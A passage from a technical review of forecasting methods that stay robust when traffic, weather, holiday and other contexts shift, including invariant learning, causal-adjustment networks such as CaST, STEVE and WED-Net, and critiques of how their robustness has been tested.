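| EIIL with RevIN | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.343 |
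| FOIL | 0.136 | 0.088 | 0.210 |

FOIL has the lowest error on all three datasets, but it includes RevIN, which alone achieves 95 to 99 percent of the improvement over ERM. RevIN is therefore the fairer baseline, and FOIL's error is 11 to 20 percent lower than RevIN's. Adding IRM to RevIN lowers the error by only 1 to 5 percent. Without RevIN, V-REx and GroupDRO barely change the error on exchange rates and raise it on the second transformer.

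Even FOIL's 9 to 10 percent lead over the best alternative in this table is uncertain. In their main results, Liu and colleagues report an MSE for FOIL of 0.142 on exchange rates and 0.222 on the second transformer, for what appears to be the same setting. With those figures, its lead on these two datasets falls to about 5 or 6 percent.

FOIL improved PatchTST, which already rescales its inputs, less than it improved Informer. Averaged over six horizons, FOIL lowered PatchTST's MSE by 10 to 11 percent on the transformer data and by 31 percent on exchange rates, compared with 78 to 85 percent for Informer. The exchange-rate figure may overstate FOIL's benefit, because PatchTST probably fitted poorly without it. PatchTST's own MSE was no lower at 24 days ahead than at 48, although exchange rates have less time to move in 24 days. FOIL reduced the MSE by 66 percent at 24 days but only 3 percent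 at 720.

It is also doubtful how much of the remaining gain comes from invariance. Liu and colleagues removed parts of FOIL one at a time, and accuracy fell the most without the normalized loss. Using a single environment, which makes the variance penalty zero, lowered accuracy less. It even gave better forecasts than inferring environments without the vote among neighbors, so poorly inferred environments can be worse than not dividing the data at all.

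### Where the environments come from

IRM and V-REx may have done poorly in that comparison partly because of how the training data was divided into environments. Liu and colleagues had no environment labels, so they cut the training period into 2 to 10 segments of equal length. Such segments can hide the differences that the methods need. If every segment contains the same mixture of days with v = 0.1 and v = 0.5, the best weight on bookings is 0.77 in all of them. IRM and V-REx would then keep that weight and reach the same solution as ERM.

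Equal segments make more sense when the relationship changes gradually over the years. For contexts that recur, such as weekends or rain, it seems better to group windows by context. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a similar method called ZIN, which learns to assign examples to environments using extra information about each example. For a forecaster, that information could be the date or location.

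Another option is to create environments artificially. *diffIRM* (Mo, Xiang and Di, 2025) uses a diffusion model to alter the inputs while keeping the targets the same. A second network learns a mask that marks the causal inputs, which should stay unchanged. Each set of altered data counts as an environment. The penalty is the difference between the shared forecaster's error on that set and the error of a forecaster trained only on that set.

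Mo and colleagues tested this on weekly visits to 172 New York zip code areas and on two California traffic datasets. All the methods in the table use the same neural network, and the figures are MAE.

| Method | New York visits | Bay Area traffic | San Bernardino traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 828.0 | 23.9 | 18.4 |
| IRMv1 | 468.7 | 22.7 | 18.1 |
| V-REx | 434.2 | 23.1 | 18.1 |
| Altered data, no invariance penalty | 221.1 | 22.2 | 17.4 |
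| diffIRM | 102.5 | 21.2 | 16.1 |

On traffic data, diffIRM lowered the error by 11 to 13 percent compared with ERM, while IRMv1 and V-REx lowered it by only 2 to 5 percent. Using the altered data without the penalty produced between two fifths and two thirds of diffIRM's gain, so the penalty does seem to help.

The 88 percent reduction on New York visits is much larger, and Mo and colleagues attribute it to the pandemic, which changed the patterns in the test period. However, the dataset has only 90 weeks, with 56 for training and 16 for testing. The result also depends heavily on input length. With one week of history instead of three, diffIRM's error was 463.6, while ERM's rose only from 828.0 to 934.5. A test on a second disruption would show whether the gain holds beyond one unusual winter.

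Mo and colleagues proved that diffIRM's training objective identifies the causal inputs if the mask has already identified them, and fails otherwise. In the New York data, the mask gave more importance to COVID-19 case counts in January 2022 than a year earlier. This is plausible, since people may have responded more to cases during the Omicron wave, but an input whose effect grows is hard to reconcile with the invariance assumption. Mo and colleagues add that the competing networks make diffIRM harder to train than other methods, and that it does not handle changes within the test period.

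Wang and Liu (2026), in *RiskTraf*, define environments by the state of traffic. Road sensors record flow (the number of vehicles), speed, and occupancy, which is the share of time a vehicle is over the sensor. In congestion, speed falls and occupancy rises. RiskTraf calculates a score for each lookback window,

ρ = standardized mean occupancy − standardized mean speed

and sorts the windows in each training batch into four groups, from free-flowing to congested. It leaves an already trained forecaster unchanged and trains a small extra network to correct its output. The training loss combines the V-REx penalty with two further penalties for larger errors at higher levels of congestion. If the correction does not lower the MAE on validation data, RiskTraf discards it.

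Wang and Liu added RiskTraf to 12 forecasters on four Californian datasets, and the test MAE fell in all 48 cases. For STDN, the most accurate of the 12, it fell by 3 to 6 percent. The largest reductions, up to 77 percent, were for DCRNN. But DCRNN's error without RiskTraf was two to six times that of STGCN, another older model, so its original training had probably gone wrong. STDN with RiskTraf also had a lower MAE than four separate robustness methods, including Dish-TS, but so did STDN without RiskTraf.

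The choice of environments seems to matter a great deal. On one dataset, correction lowered Graph WaveNet's MAE from 19.65 to 19.52 with environments based on neither speed nor occupancy, to 19.50 with environments based on occupancy alone, and to 17.43 with environments based on both. The size of the last improvement is surprising because congestion affects speed and occupancy together, so sorting by occupancy alone should produce groups fairly similar to those from sorting by both. Until this difference is explained, the results are tentative evidence that traffic levels make good environments.

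RiskTraf averages speed and occupancy over all sensors in a district, sometimes more than a thousand. A crash on one road would hardly change the score, so the four groups probably separate rush hours from quiet periods more than they separate incidents from normal traffic. The test period also covers the same range of traffic states as the training period, and Wang and Liu report errors averaged over all of them. A test that left the most congested quarter out of training would be closer to the problem V-REx was designed to solve.

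## How do methods separate the effect of context from the ordinary pattern?

Some alternatives to invariant learning use context in the forecast but process it in a separate part of the network, so that its effect does not mix with the ordinary pattern. Researchers often justify these methods with back-door adjustment, a formula for estimating causal effects. The networks depart from the formula, but this mostly helps forecasting.

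### What back-door adjustment calculates

Let the context C be a confounder of the past X and the future Y, and write do(X) for setting X by hand. Back-door adjustment estimates what would follow:

P(Y|do(X)) = Σ_c P(Y|X,c) P(c)

Xia and colleagues derive the formula in three steps. They first use the rule of total probability to split the left side into Σ_c P(Y|do(X),c) P(c|do(X)). Second, setting X by hand does not change the context, because context is a cause of X, not an effect, so P(c|do(X)) is simply P(c). Third, within a single context, X and Y have no common cause left, so setting X to a value and observing that value give the same distribution of Y. This step holds only if C includes every common cause of X and Y.

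The formula differs from an ordinary forecast only in its weights, which are P(c) instead of P(c|X). In the bike-hire example, where a fifth of the mornings with 50 trips were holidays, the forecast with the least squared error was 68 evening trips. Suppose that holidays make up 5 percent of all days, and that 60 evening trips follow a 50-trip morning on any workday and 100 on any holiday. Back-door adjustment then gives

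0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 100 = 62

On a holiday, the adjusted forecast is 38 trips too low, compared with 32 for the unadjusted one. On a workday, it is 2 trips too high instead of 8. Adjustment raises the mean squared error over all mornings with 50 trips from 256 to 292. It would lower the error only if the share of holidays among these mornings fell below an eighth.

The average of 62 evening trips is correct if an operator fixes the number of morning trips at 50 every day, because the morning count then carries no information about the type of day. But a forecaster observes the morning count rather than setting it, so it needs P(Y|X), or better, P(Y|X,c) for today's context, which gives 100 evening trips on a holiday.

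### A codebook of environments

CaST, the network that Xia and colleagues built, infers context from the sensor readings themselves. One part of the network summarizes slow influences, such as the season, in an environment vector for each sensor. Another part summarizes local and periodic patterns in what Xia and colleagues call an entity vector. CaST also learns a codebook of 3 to 20 vectors, each representing one type of environment. During training, it replaces each environment vector with the nearest vector in the codebook.

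To keep the two parts separate, a classifier predicts CaST's selected code from the entity vector. A penalty pushes the classifier's predictions toward equal probabilities for all codes, so that the entity vector carries little information about the environment.

Once in use, CaST averages all the codes instead of picking one, weighting each by the estimated probability of its environment. Xia and colleagues intend this to cover unseen conditions. For example, a mild day could be represented by a mixture of the codes for hot and cold days. This seems less promising for a city's first snowstorm, which may not resemble any mixture of earlier conditions.

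CaST makes a single forecast from a weighted mixture of codes, with weights that depend on the current input. This differs from the back-door formula, which would require a separate forecast for each code, averaged by how common each code is overall. CaST's weights therefore act more like P(c|X) than P(c). On a holiday, unusual traffic in the last few hours can shift them toward a suitable code, whereas the formula's weights would stay the same.

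*STDCformer* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses information about time and place to represent context, instead of inferring it only from past flows. It starts from the standard formula but replaces the sum over contexts with two terms, one for time and one for place, and lets the network learn their weights. Every observation has both a time and a place, so the result is more a learned mixture of two kinds of information than an average over alternative contexts.

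### Front-door adjustment for links between places

CaST treats a sensor's surroundings differently, because listing every possible set of surroundings would take too much computation. Xia and colleagues turn to front-door adjustment, which does not require data on the confounder. It requires a mediator M, a variable that transmits the whole effect of X on Y and that the confounder does not affect directly:

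P(Y|do(X)) = Σ_m P(m|X) Σ_x′ P(Y|m,x′) P(x′)

P(m|X) describes how the input affects the mediator. The inner sum describes how the mediator affects the outcome, after adjustment for the input.

In CaST, M is a filtered version of each sensor's entity vector. The filter treats the links between sensors as points in a second graph, so a change in one link can spread to others. After a crash between two sensors, for example, a sensor further along receives a smaller share of its traffic from the blocked road and a larger share from other roads. The strength of each link then determines how much information the network passes along it.

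The network again makes only one forecast instead of summing over x′. That sum would be hard to calculate because CaST computes M from X. Each input therefore occurs with only one value of M, and the data contain none of the other combinations of m and x′ that the formula needs.

Xia and colleagues tested CaST on traffic in San Bernardino and on fine-particle pollution in Beijing and Guangzhou. CaST had the lowest MAE of ten methods on all three datasets, but its margins over the runner-up were small: 16.44 versus 17.06 on traffic, 22.90 versus 23.43 in Beijing, and 12.36 versus 12.43 in Guangzhou. The Guangzhou margin is smaller than the runner-up's variation between runs.

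The environment part may account for little of this lead, since removing it had a fairly slight effect, while removing the entity part hurt accuracy much more. When Xia and colleagues replaced the filter on links with a more common method, the Beijing MAE rose to 23.77, worse than the runner-up's. The codes seem to carry some information about weather, although CaST received no weather data. At one Beijing station, a code associated with low temperature and high pressure became much more common in the test months of November and December. But Xia and colleagues report only average errors, so it isn't clear whether CaST helps most when the environment is unusual.

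### How STEVE builds two forecasts

Ji and colleagues object to a fixed list of contexts. Rainfall, for example, is continuous. If a method divides it into narrow bands, each band has too little data, and if the bands are wide, the adjustment leaves some of the effect of rain in place. Their network, STEVE, represents context as a mixture from the start:

1. Two encoders process the same recent traffic and produce two sets of features, one for context and one for everything else.
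2. STEVE compares the context features with a bank of 64 or 128 learned vectors b_k and forms a context vector c = Σ_k α_k b_k. The weights α_k are positive and sum to one. A rainy rush hour could be a mixture of a vector for rain and one for rush hours.
3. Three auxiliary tasks train the context vector to carry useful information. From this vector, the network must identify the location, the hour and type of day, and the traffic load.
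4. Two penalties push the same information out of the remaining features.
5. Each part makes its own forecast, and STEVE adds them: ŷ = λ ŷ_context + ŷ_rest. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the context vector.

One of the penalties in step 4 uses gradient reversal. A small network, the discriminator, is trained to perform the three auxiliary tasks using only the remaining features. Training changes the discriminator's parameters in the direction that lowers its error. The same error signal also passes back to the encoder that produced the features, but a gradient reversal layer first multiplies it by a negative number, so the encoder changes in the direction that makes the discriminator worse. If this works, the features end up containing little that the discriminator can use.

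The other penalty is on mutual information, which measures how much one set of features H reveals about another set C:

I(H;C) = E[ log( P(H,C) / (P(H) P(C)) ) ]

The mutual information between the features H and C is zero only when they are independent. STEVE can't calculate it exactly because the distributions are unknown, so it trains a network to predict H from C and compares how well the network does when H and C come from the same example with how well it does when they come from different examples. The penalty increases with this difference.

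STEVE's equation weights contexts by P(C|X), although Ji and colleagues describe the method as an extension of back-door adjustment, which weights them by P(C). Like CaST, STEVE infers one context from the input and does not average over the others.

STEVE also assigns location, hour and type of day to the context part, although these explain much of what most people would call the ordinary traffic pattern. The traffic-load task puts even more of that pattern into context, because its label is the future flow itself, divided by the location's past maximum and rounded up to one of six levels. Gradient reversal on this task pushes the remaining features to discard information about roughly how much traffic is coming, while the main forecasting loss pushes them to keep it, so the context part probably has to do a large share of the forecasting.

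### STEVE's holiday and weather tests

Ji and colleagues tested STEVE on two bike-hire datasets and one taxi dataset from New York, and on taxi data from Beijing. They trained each forecaster on workdays and holidays in a ratio of about 5 to 2, then tested it separately on workdays and holidays. The ratio indicates that most of the "holidays" are weekends. This test changes the mixture of contexts but does not introduce a new context.

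The New York taxi data run from 1 January to 1 March 2015, and the test set is the last 20 percent, about 12 days. If the split follows the calendar, the test set starts around 18 February, two days after Presidents' Day, and contains four weekend days and no US public holiday. The later bike dataset, which ends on 29 August 2016, has no public holiday in its test period either. The other two test periods probably include one holiday each, Labor Day in New York and the Dragon Boat Festival in Beijing, but the published averages combine these holidays with ordinary weekends.

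The forecasts also reach only one step ahead, either half an hour or an hour. Each forecaster receives the last four hours of traffic and the traffic around the same time on the three previous days. By late morning on a holiday, the input already shows that there was no morning rush hour.

This may be why STGCN, a much simpler network that does not treat context specially, performs well. Its MAE on the New York taxi data was 11.38 on workdays and 11.32 on holidays. The table compares its mean absolute percentage error with STEVE's.

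| Dataset | STGCN, workdays | STEVE, workdays | STGCN, holidays | STEVE, holidays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York taxis | 18.90 | 16.46 | 18.69 | 16.06 |
| New York bikes, 2014 | 25.28 | 22.89 | 29.98 | 26.13 |
| New York bikes, 2016 | 25.09 | 20.57 | 30.71 | 25.31 |
| Beijing taxis | 14.91 | 13.97 | 19.34 | 18.95 |

STEVE is more accurate in every column, by 6 to 18 percent on workdays and 2 to 18 percent on holidays. If its treatment of context protected it from a change in the mixture, its lead should be clearly larger on holidays, which are less common in training. The lead is slightly larger on holidays in two datasets, about the same in one and smaller in Beijing. STEVE therefore looks like a better forecaster in general, but there is little evidence that its advantage is greater on holidays.

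Ji and colleagues also removed parts of STEVE to see which ones matter. The full network's average of workday and holiday MAE was 4.87 in the 2016 bike data and 10.94 in the Beijing data. The average rose to 5.04 and 11.13 without the bank of context vectors, and to 5.03 and 11.00 without the mutual-information penalty. The best competing method had 5.39 and 11.55. Removing the bank therefore eliminated about a third of STEVE's lead in both datasets, while removing the penalty eliminated about a third in the bike data and a tenth in the Beijing data. The rest of the lead must come from other parts of the design.

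Ji and colleagues also collected weather records for the New York taxi data, kept them out of training, and compared the errors of STEVE and three other methods on sunny, cloudy and snowy days. STEVE's error was the lowest of the four in all three conditions. They describe weather as an unseen confounder, but they withheld only the weather records. The training period includes the blizzard of late January 2015, so the network had very likely trained on traffic in snow without a label for it.

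STEVE's context vectors from snowy days lay close together and far from those of sunny days. This suggests that STEVE can infer snow from traffic. However, the dataset covers only two months, so the snowy examples may come from a few dates and resemble one another for other reasons.

### A separate branch for weather

Rain affects some parts of a city more than others. During a storm in New York on 14 March 2017, taxi trips fell all day, but in one district they fell so sharply that they dropped to the level of a normally quieter district. *WED-Net* (Hong, Chang and Zhou, 2026) therefore gives its forecaster separate weather readings for each district, estimated from nearby stations. The forecaster uses traffic and weather from the last 12 time steps to predict taxi flow over the next 12. It receives no weather forecast, so it can anticipate rain only if the recent readings show signs of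 it.

WED-Net has two branches, and both use attention, an operation that forms weighted averages of features and chooses the weights according to how well the features match. In the ordinary branch, each district's traffic features draw on traffic at other times and places. In the weather branch, the traffic features determine the weights, but the features that enter the average describe weather. Each branch also retrieves typical patterns from a learned memory. A gate then combines the two results:

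h = α h_ordinary + (1 − α) h_weather

The gate calculates α separately for each case, so the weather branch can have more influence on the forecast during a storm. To keep weather out of the ordinary branch, a discriminator is trained to identify the weather condition from that branch's features, while gradient reversal trains the branch to make the condition harder to identify. Hong and colleagues got the best results when they gave this adversarial penalty a small weight. A larger weight made forecasts slightly worse in New York and Chicago, so enforcing the separation more strongly does not necessarily improve accuracy.

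The second part of the method, causal augmentation, creates extra training examples for rainy periods. Hong and colleagues first train WED-Net to reconstruct the data, then examine its attention weights. For each district, they treat the districts and time steps with the highest weights as causes and the rest as irrelevant. They then copy each rainy example several times and replace the irrelevant values with values from a dry period at the same hour and on the same type of day. A forecaster trained on these copies should learn to ignore the values that differ between them.

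This method is in one respect closer to back-door adjustment than CaST or STEVE are, because it actually pairs the same causes with many different values of the other inputs. But it averages over supposedly irrelevant traffic and weather readings rather than over weather conditions, and it draws the replacement values only from dry periods.

The procedure also depends on attention weights reliably indicating causes. If the first network relies on a spurious link between two districts, that link will have a high weight and the augmentation will preserve it. Song and colleagues' experiment gives another reason for doubt, because traffic forecasters kept most of their advantage without the weights that distinguished sensors from one another.

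### WED-Net in the rain

Hong and colleagues tested WED-Net on taxi data from three US cities and reported errors separately for "extreme" weather, which they define as average precipitation above 0.1 inches (2.5 mm) an hour, roughly where moderate rain begins. Between 22 and 27 percent of the test examples meet this definition, so the results concern a fairly common context and provide little evidence about rare storms.

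All the forecasters in the table received weather data. The figures are MAE, and every row except the last includes causal augmentation.

| Forecaster | New York, rain | New York, other | Chicago, rain | Chicago, other | Washington, rain | Washington, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STGCN | 0.3614 | 0.3527 | 0.0980 | 0.0943 | 0.1636 | 0.1605 |
| Graph WaveNet | 0.1750 | 0.1688 | 0.0501 | 0.0489 | 0.0998 | 0.0917 |
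| STAEformer | 0.1568 | 0.1408 | 0.0431 | 0.0400 | 0.0950 | 0.0910 |
| WED-Net | 0.1172 | 0.1152 | 0.0372 | 0.0347 | 0.0863 | 0.0825 |
| WED-Net, no augmentation | 0.1281 | 0.1206 | 0.0386 | 0.0358 | 0.0871 | 0.0887 |

WED-Net has the lowest error in every column, but its error is 2 to 7 percent higher in rain than in other weather, compared with 2 to 4 percent for STGCN. Rain of this intensity does not seem to make the task much harder for either model. In New York, WED-Net's lead over STAEformer, which also relies on attention, is 25 percent in rain and 18 percent in other weather. In Chicago and Washington, its lead is about the same in both conditions.

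Augmentation lowered WED-Net's error in rain by 9 percent in New York, 4 percent in Chicago and 1 percent in Washington. In Washington the error fell more in other weather, by 7 percent, even though all the added examples were copies of rainy ones. Some of the benefit may simply come from training on more varied data.

When Hong and colleagues removed parts of the network, forecasts worsened most without the weather data and its branch, especially in rain. Removing the discriminator also made forecasts worse, most clearly in Washington. Including weather in the forecast therefore helped more than keeping it out of the ordinary branch.

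### Forecasting from the stable part alone

STEVE and WED-Net both keep a context branch and use it in every forecast. They remove context from one part of the network only because another part handles it. Other methods leave context out of the forecast.

*Memory-enhanced Invariant Prompt Learning for Urban Flow Prediction under Distribution Shifts* (Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIP, a method that separates the effect of context from the ordinary pattern by comparing each location's current features with a learned memory. MIP forms an "invariant" vector from the memory entries that match best and a "variant" vector from those that match worst. During training, it randomly swaps variant vectors between places and times, and penalizes both the average error and the variance of the errors. The final forecaster uses only the invariant vectors.

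This avoids having to define environments. But as with V-REx, the penalty also rises when some cases are harder to predict than others, for example when a busy station has naturally larger errors.

MIP's gains are small. On Los Angeles traffic speeds, its average MAE was 3.46, slightly worse than the best competitor's 3.42, although its root mean squared error was the lowest. On New York bike data, its MAE was 4.87 for arrivals and 5.03 for departures, compared with 4.88 and 5.09 for the runners-up. These tests do not compare MIP directly with STEVE or WED-Net. Deng, Xiao and de Rijke warn more generally in *Adaptive Latent Decomposition for Domain Generalization in Time Series Forecasting* that relying only on features shared across domains can reduce accuracy.

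### Can data alone identify the two parts?

A penalty can make two parts of a network independent without ensuring that one contains context and the other the ordinary pattern. Suppose that the effect of rain, r, and ordinary variation in demand, o, are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define

u = (r + o)/√2 and v = (r − o)/√2

These also have variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so u and v are independent too. A network that stores u and v can reproduce the data as well as one that stores r and o, with an equally low mutual-information penalty, but a change in rain now affects both u and v.

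Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this problem is general. For any set of two or more independent hidden factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to mix them completely without changing their joint distribution. A method that receives only the observations cannot tell the original factors from the mixed ones without further assumptions about both the model and the data.

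They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to separate the factors. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the well-separated models seemed impossible to identify without labels. They did not find that better separation reduced the data needed for later tasks. Time series could be easier than images, since the order of observations provides extra information.

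Ji and colleagues cite this result as a reason for their auxiliary tasks. Their comparison included four methods that separate components without such labels, for example by splitting a series into trend and season. In the New York taxi data, these methods had an average MAE of 12.70 to 16.85 on workdays and holidays, compared with 11.35 for STGCN. One of the four, CoST, was not designed for data with links between places, so the lack of labels may not fully explain their poor results.

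Labels can partly separate the effect of context from the ordinary pattern. WED-Net's weather readings determine what its weather branch can contain, and STEVE's calendar labels tie its context vector to the type of day. But a discriminator removes only what its labels describe, so if a concert fills the roads on a dry evening, nothing in WED-Net's training removes the concert's effect from the ordinary branch. CaST has no labels for its environments, so the link between one of its codes and winter weather is encouraging, but its training doesn't guarantee such a link.

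Sudden interruptions can partly substitute for labels. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Long-Short Term State Under Unknown Interventions for Online Time Series Forecasting*, assume that the observations depend on two groups of hidden states. Long-term states always depend on their own past, and short-term states usually do too, except when an intervention at a random, unknown time makes their new values depend only on noise. In their example, an exchange rate depends on government revenue, which is long-term, and on customs duties, which are short-term because a new tariff policy can change them overnight.

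These interruptions make the two groups behave differently, which breaks the symmetry in the example with u and v. Cai, Huang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a model that fits the data with the fewest possible links among short-term states will separate the two groups. It may still mix the states within a group. They used this result to build a forecaster called LSTD, which has one encoder for each group. One constraint keeps the relationships among long-term states steady over time, and another discourages the short-term states from depending on their past values. They report that LSTD outperformed existing methods that update as new data arrive. Lower error does not confirm that LSTD separated the two groups correctly, because nobody can observe the true hidden states.

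The proof requires demanding conditions. Hidden states must not affect one another within a single time step, and Cai, Huang and colleagues suggest sampling more often to achieve this. The proof also covers only some kinds of interruption. A road accident might qualify, but a public holiday follows the calendar, and a lasting move to working from home also changes the long-term pattern.

The observations at each moment must also determine all the hidden states. A single bike station's count would not do this, because 60 trips could mean ordinary demand of 60 in dry weather, or ordinary demand of 80 with 20 trips lost to rain. Counts from several stations would help if rain affected them differently, and a rain gauge would provide the missing information directly.

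## How is robustness tested, and what have the tests shown?

Researchers judge robustness mainly by forecast error under changed conditions. They change the conditions in several ways, and success in one kind of test is weak evidence of success in another. For example, STEVE's comparison of workdays and holidays did not include any kind of day that was absent from the training data.

### What different tests can show

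| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Score one regime separately, after training on all of them | The method copes with a rare context | How it would do in a context absent from training |
| Withhold a regime from training | The method copes with an absent context | Whether the regime itself made the difference, or something that goes with it |
| Test on a later year | The method copes with real change over time | Which change mattered, and whether other years would be similar |
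| Remove sensors, or test on new ones | The method does not need a fixed set of sensors | How it copes with weather, holidays or lockdowns |
| Add a spurious feature of known strength | The method can ignore that feature | Whether real spurious features behave like it |

Scoring holidays separately is enough to answer most questions about them. As with STEVE, a larger lead over other models on holidays than on other days would suggest that a model handles holidays better.

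Withholding a regime from training is a harder test, but it can remove more than intended. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) assembles ten time-series benchmarks, most of them classification tasks. In one, a network identifies stages of sleep from recordings made with five different machines. With ERM, accuracy was 75.1 percent when the training data covered all five machines and averaged 62.8 percent on a machine left out of training. The largest fall, from 63 to 40 percent, was on a machine whose participants had a mean age of 73, compared with 26 to 37 for the other four. Leaving out that machine probably also left out most of the older people, so age may explain part of the fall. Similarly, removing snowy days from a traffic dataset also removes much of its January data.

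Sensor tests reveal less about how forecasters handle changes in context. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Spatiotemporal Model in Urban Scenario* that earlier robustness studies removed selected sensors or added artificial noise. Removing a sensor changes the model's inputs but not the traffic itself, so it resembles an equipment fault more than a storm.

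A stricter test moves the forecaster to another road network. *VaryST* (2026) tested its forecaster, also called VaryST, on a Californian network it had not trained on. Its MAE was 5 percent higher than when it was trained on that network, compared with 64 percent higher for a competitor, STD-PLM. The same increase in error is a smaller percentage for a method that was less accurate to begin with, so these percentages should be reported with the actual errors.

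### A planted feature

With real data, researchers rarely know which relationships are spurious. Liu, Cadei and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting*, avoided this problem by planting one. Their forecaster receives 3.2 seconds of a pedestrian's path and predicts the next 4.8 seconds. They added a third input to the two coordinates:

σ = α(γ + 1)

Here γ is the squared change in the pedestrian's velocity over the next eight time steps, and α sets the strength of the feature. The variable σ is meant to represent the level of measurement noise. In a crowd, people block the camera's view and swerve around one another, so noisy readings and curved paths tend to occur together.

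Liu, Cadei and colleagues trained on recordings from four places, with α set to 1, 2, 4 and 8, and tested on recordings from a fifth, with α between 1 and 64. At α = 64, a person walking in a straight line (γ = 0) has σ = 64. In the training environment with α = 8, only a person changing velocity sharply (γ = 7) would have that value.

All the methods did well when α was 8 or less. At α = 64, the average distance between predicted and true positions rose to about 3.0 for ERM, roughly three times its error in the training range. It rose to about 2.5 for an earlier method that tries to subtract bias. A forecaster trained with a penalty much like IRMv1's was far less sensitive to α, and a heavier penalty made it even more stable.

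*ComS2T* (2024) uses a linear forecaster to explain why such errors grow. The forecaster predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is spurious. If x₂ becomes q times as large, its contribution to the error grows by the same factor. In the pedestrian test, α rose to eight times its highest training value, but ERM's error only tripled. Part of the original error had other sources, and a neural network does not necessarily respond in proportion to its inputs.

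This is good evidence that invariant training can work when its conditions hold. The conditions were favorable, though, with one planted feature and four environments, each with a different strength. The formula also calculates σ from the pedestrian's future movement, so the input contains part of the answer, and the link is probably stronger than crowding alone would produce.

On the original recordings, with nothing planted and one place withheld, the invariant forecaster's error was 15 percent lower than ERM's (0.457 compared with 0.536, averaged over five training runs).

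In another experiment, the factor that varied did affect the outcome. Liu, Cadei and colleagues simulated pedestrians who kept at least 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 meters apart, then tested on pedestrians who kept 0.6 meters apart. Invariant training barely reduced the error, from 0.192 with ERM to 0.191. The error fell to 0.112 when the researchers added a second encoder that received examples of how people in each environment moved, and to 0.107 when they combined this encoder with invariant training. Some of that improvement must come from the extra information.

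### Choosing settings without the test data

The strength chosen for an invariance penalty can determine the result. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They built DomainBed, which compares nine methods on seven image datasets under three of these rules, and found that carefully implemented empirical risk minimization (ERM) matched the best methods.

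WOODS extended this approach to time series and included a test that shows how much the rule can matter. Each signal has a low-frequency and a high-frequency component, and the task is to sort signals into two classes. The high frequency indicates the right class 75 percent of the time in every environment. The low frequency is right 80 and 90 percent of the time in the two training environments but only 10 percent in the test environment. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues tried 20 random settings for each method and chose among the resulting models in two ways. The figures are percentages of correct answers in the test environment.

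| Method | Settings chosen on the training environments | Settings chosen on the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.9 | 12.1 |
| IRM | 10.3 | 58.8 |
| V-REx | 10.4 | 63.7 |
| GroupDRO | 10.1 | 21.5 |

Random guessing would score 50 percent, and a model that used only the high frequency would score 75 percent. IRM and V-REx came close to 75 percent only when models were selected using the test environment. Models are usually selected by their accuracy on fresh data from the training environments, where a model that relies on the low frequency scores 85 percent and one that ignores it scores 75 percent. The usual method therefore rules out the models that the penalty is supposed to produce.

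The tuning data must include a period in which the unreliable relationship has weakened or reversed. Holding out one of the two training environments for tuning would not provide this, because the low frequency is the better predictor in both. For a traffic forecaster, that could mean choosing the penalty on one winter's storms and testing on the next winter's. Without such an earlier period, there is little basis for choosing the penalty.

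### The same dates in a later year

Most traffic benchmarks test a forecaster on the weeks that follow its training data. Wang, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called ST-OOD to test forecasters after a longer gap. Its six datasets cover bike hire and taxi trips in Chicago, traffic speeds and non-emergency service requests in New York, pedestrian counts in Zurich, and traffic flow in California. They trained each forecaster on the earlier part of one year, then tested it on later dates in that year and on the same dates in a subsequent year. The bike-hire test, for example, runs from 20 October to 31 December in both years. Matching the dates keeps the season roughly the same.

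Wang, Chen and colleagues compared thirteen neural networks. STID had the best average rank in the later year. It is a fairly simple network that learns a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each location, time of day and day of the week. They also ran STID without the location embeddings, and the table compares the MAE of the two versions.

| Dataset | STID, same year | STID, later year | No location embeddings, same year | No location embeddings, later year |
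|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York service requests | 2.09 | 2.61 | 2.19 | 2.69 |
| Chicago bike hire | 1.30 | 1.91 | 1.37 | 1.92 |
| California traffic flow | 14.27 | 36.76 | 16.07 | 16.23 |
| Zurich pedestrians | 27.85 | 38.54 | 33.36 | 36.39 |
| New York traffic speeds | 4.65 | 6.19 | 5.26 | 4.47 |
| Chicago taxis | 13.73 | 19.74 | 16.47 | 22.22 |

On Californian traffic flow, STID's error rose by 158 percent, while the error of the version without location embeddings rose by 1 percent. Removing the embeddings made same-year forecasts 5 to 20 percent worse across the six datasets. It improved later-year forecasts on three datasets, and on the other three it either made little difference or made them worse.

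Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often conditions resemble those of the later year. If a change to a model raises the error by c in familiar conditions and lowers it by s in changed ones, it lowers the average error when changed conditions occur more than c/(c + s) of the time. For Californian traffic flow, c is 1.80 and s is 20.53, so removing the embeddings lowers the average error if changed conditions occur more than about 8 percent of the time. For Zurich pedestrians, the threshold is 72 percent.

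Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute the large Californian result to networks that rely too heavily on spatial relationships that later changed. Two other networks that use no location information, an LSTM and WaveNet, also had almost the same error in both years, at 16 to 17 vehicles. The other ten networks, which all use location embeddings or links between sensors, had later-year errors between 25 and 69.

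A simpler explanation may be that the data files for the two years list the sensors in a different order. Each location's embedding would then go to the wrong sensor, which would ruin the spatial models' forecasts without affecting the other models. Traffic at individual sensors evidently remained about as predictable as before, so the order is worth checking before treating the result as evidence about changing cities.

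Dropout is a less drastic remedy than removing the embeddings. It sets a random share of values to zero during training so that a network cannot depend too much on any of them. Wang, Chen and colleagues applied it to STID's location embeddings at rates from 0 to 50 percent. On Californian traffic flow, moderate dropout cut the later-year root mean squared error (RMSE) from 54 to 24, compared with 27.8 for the version without embeddings, and changed the same-year RMSE by only about 3. On New York speeds, it lowered the later-year RMSE by about 1 with almost no loss of same-year accuracy. Dropout also helped Graph WaveNet.

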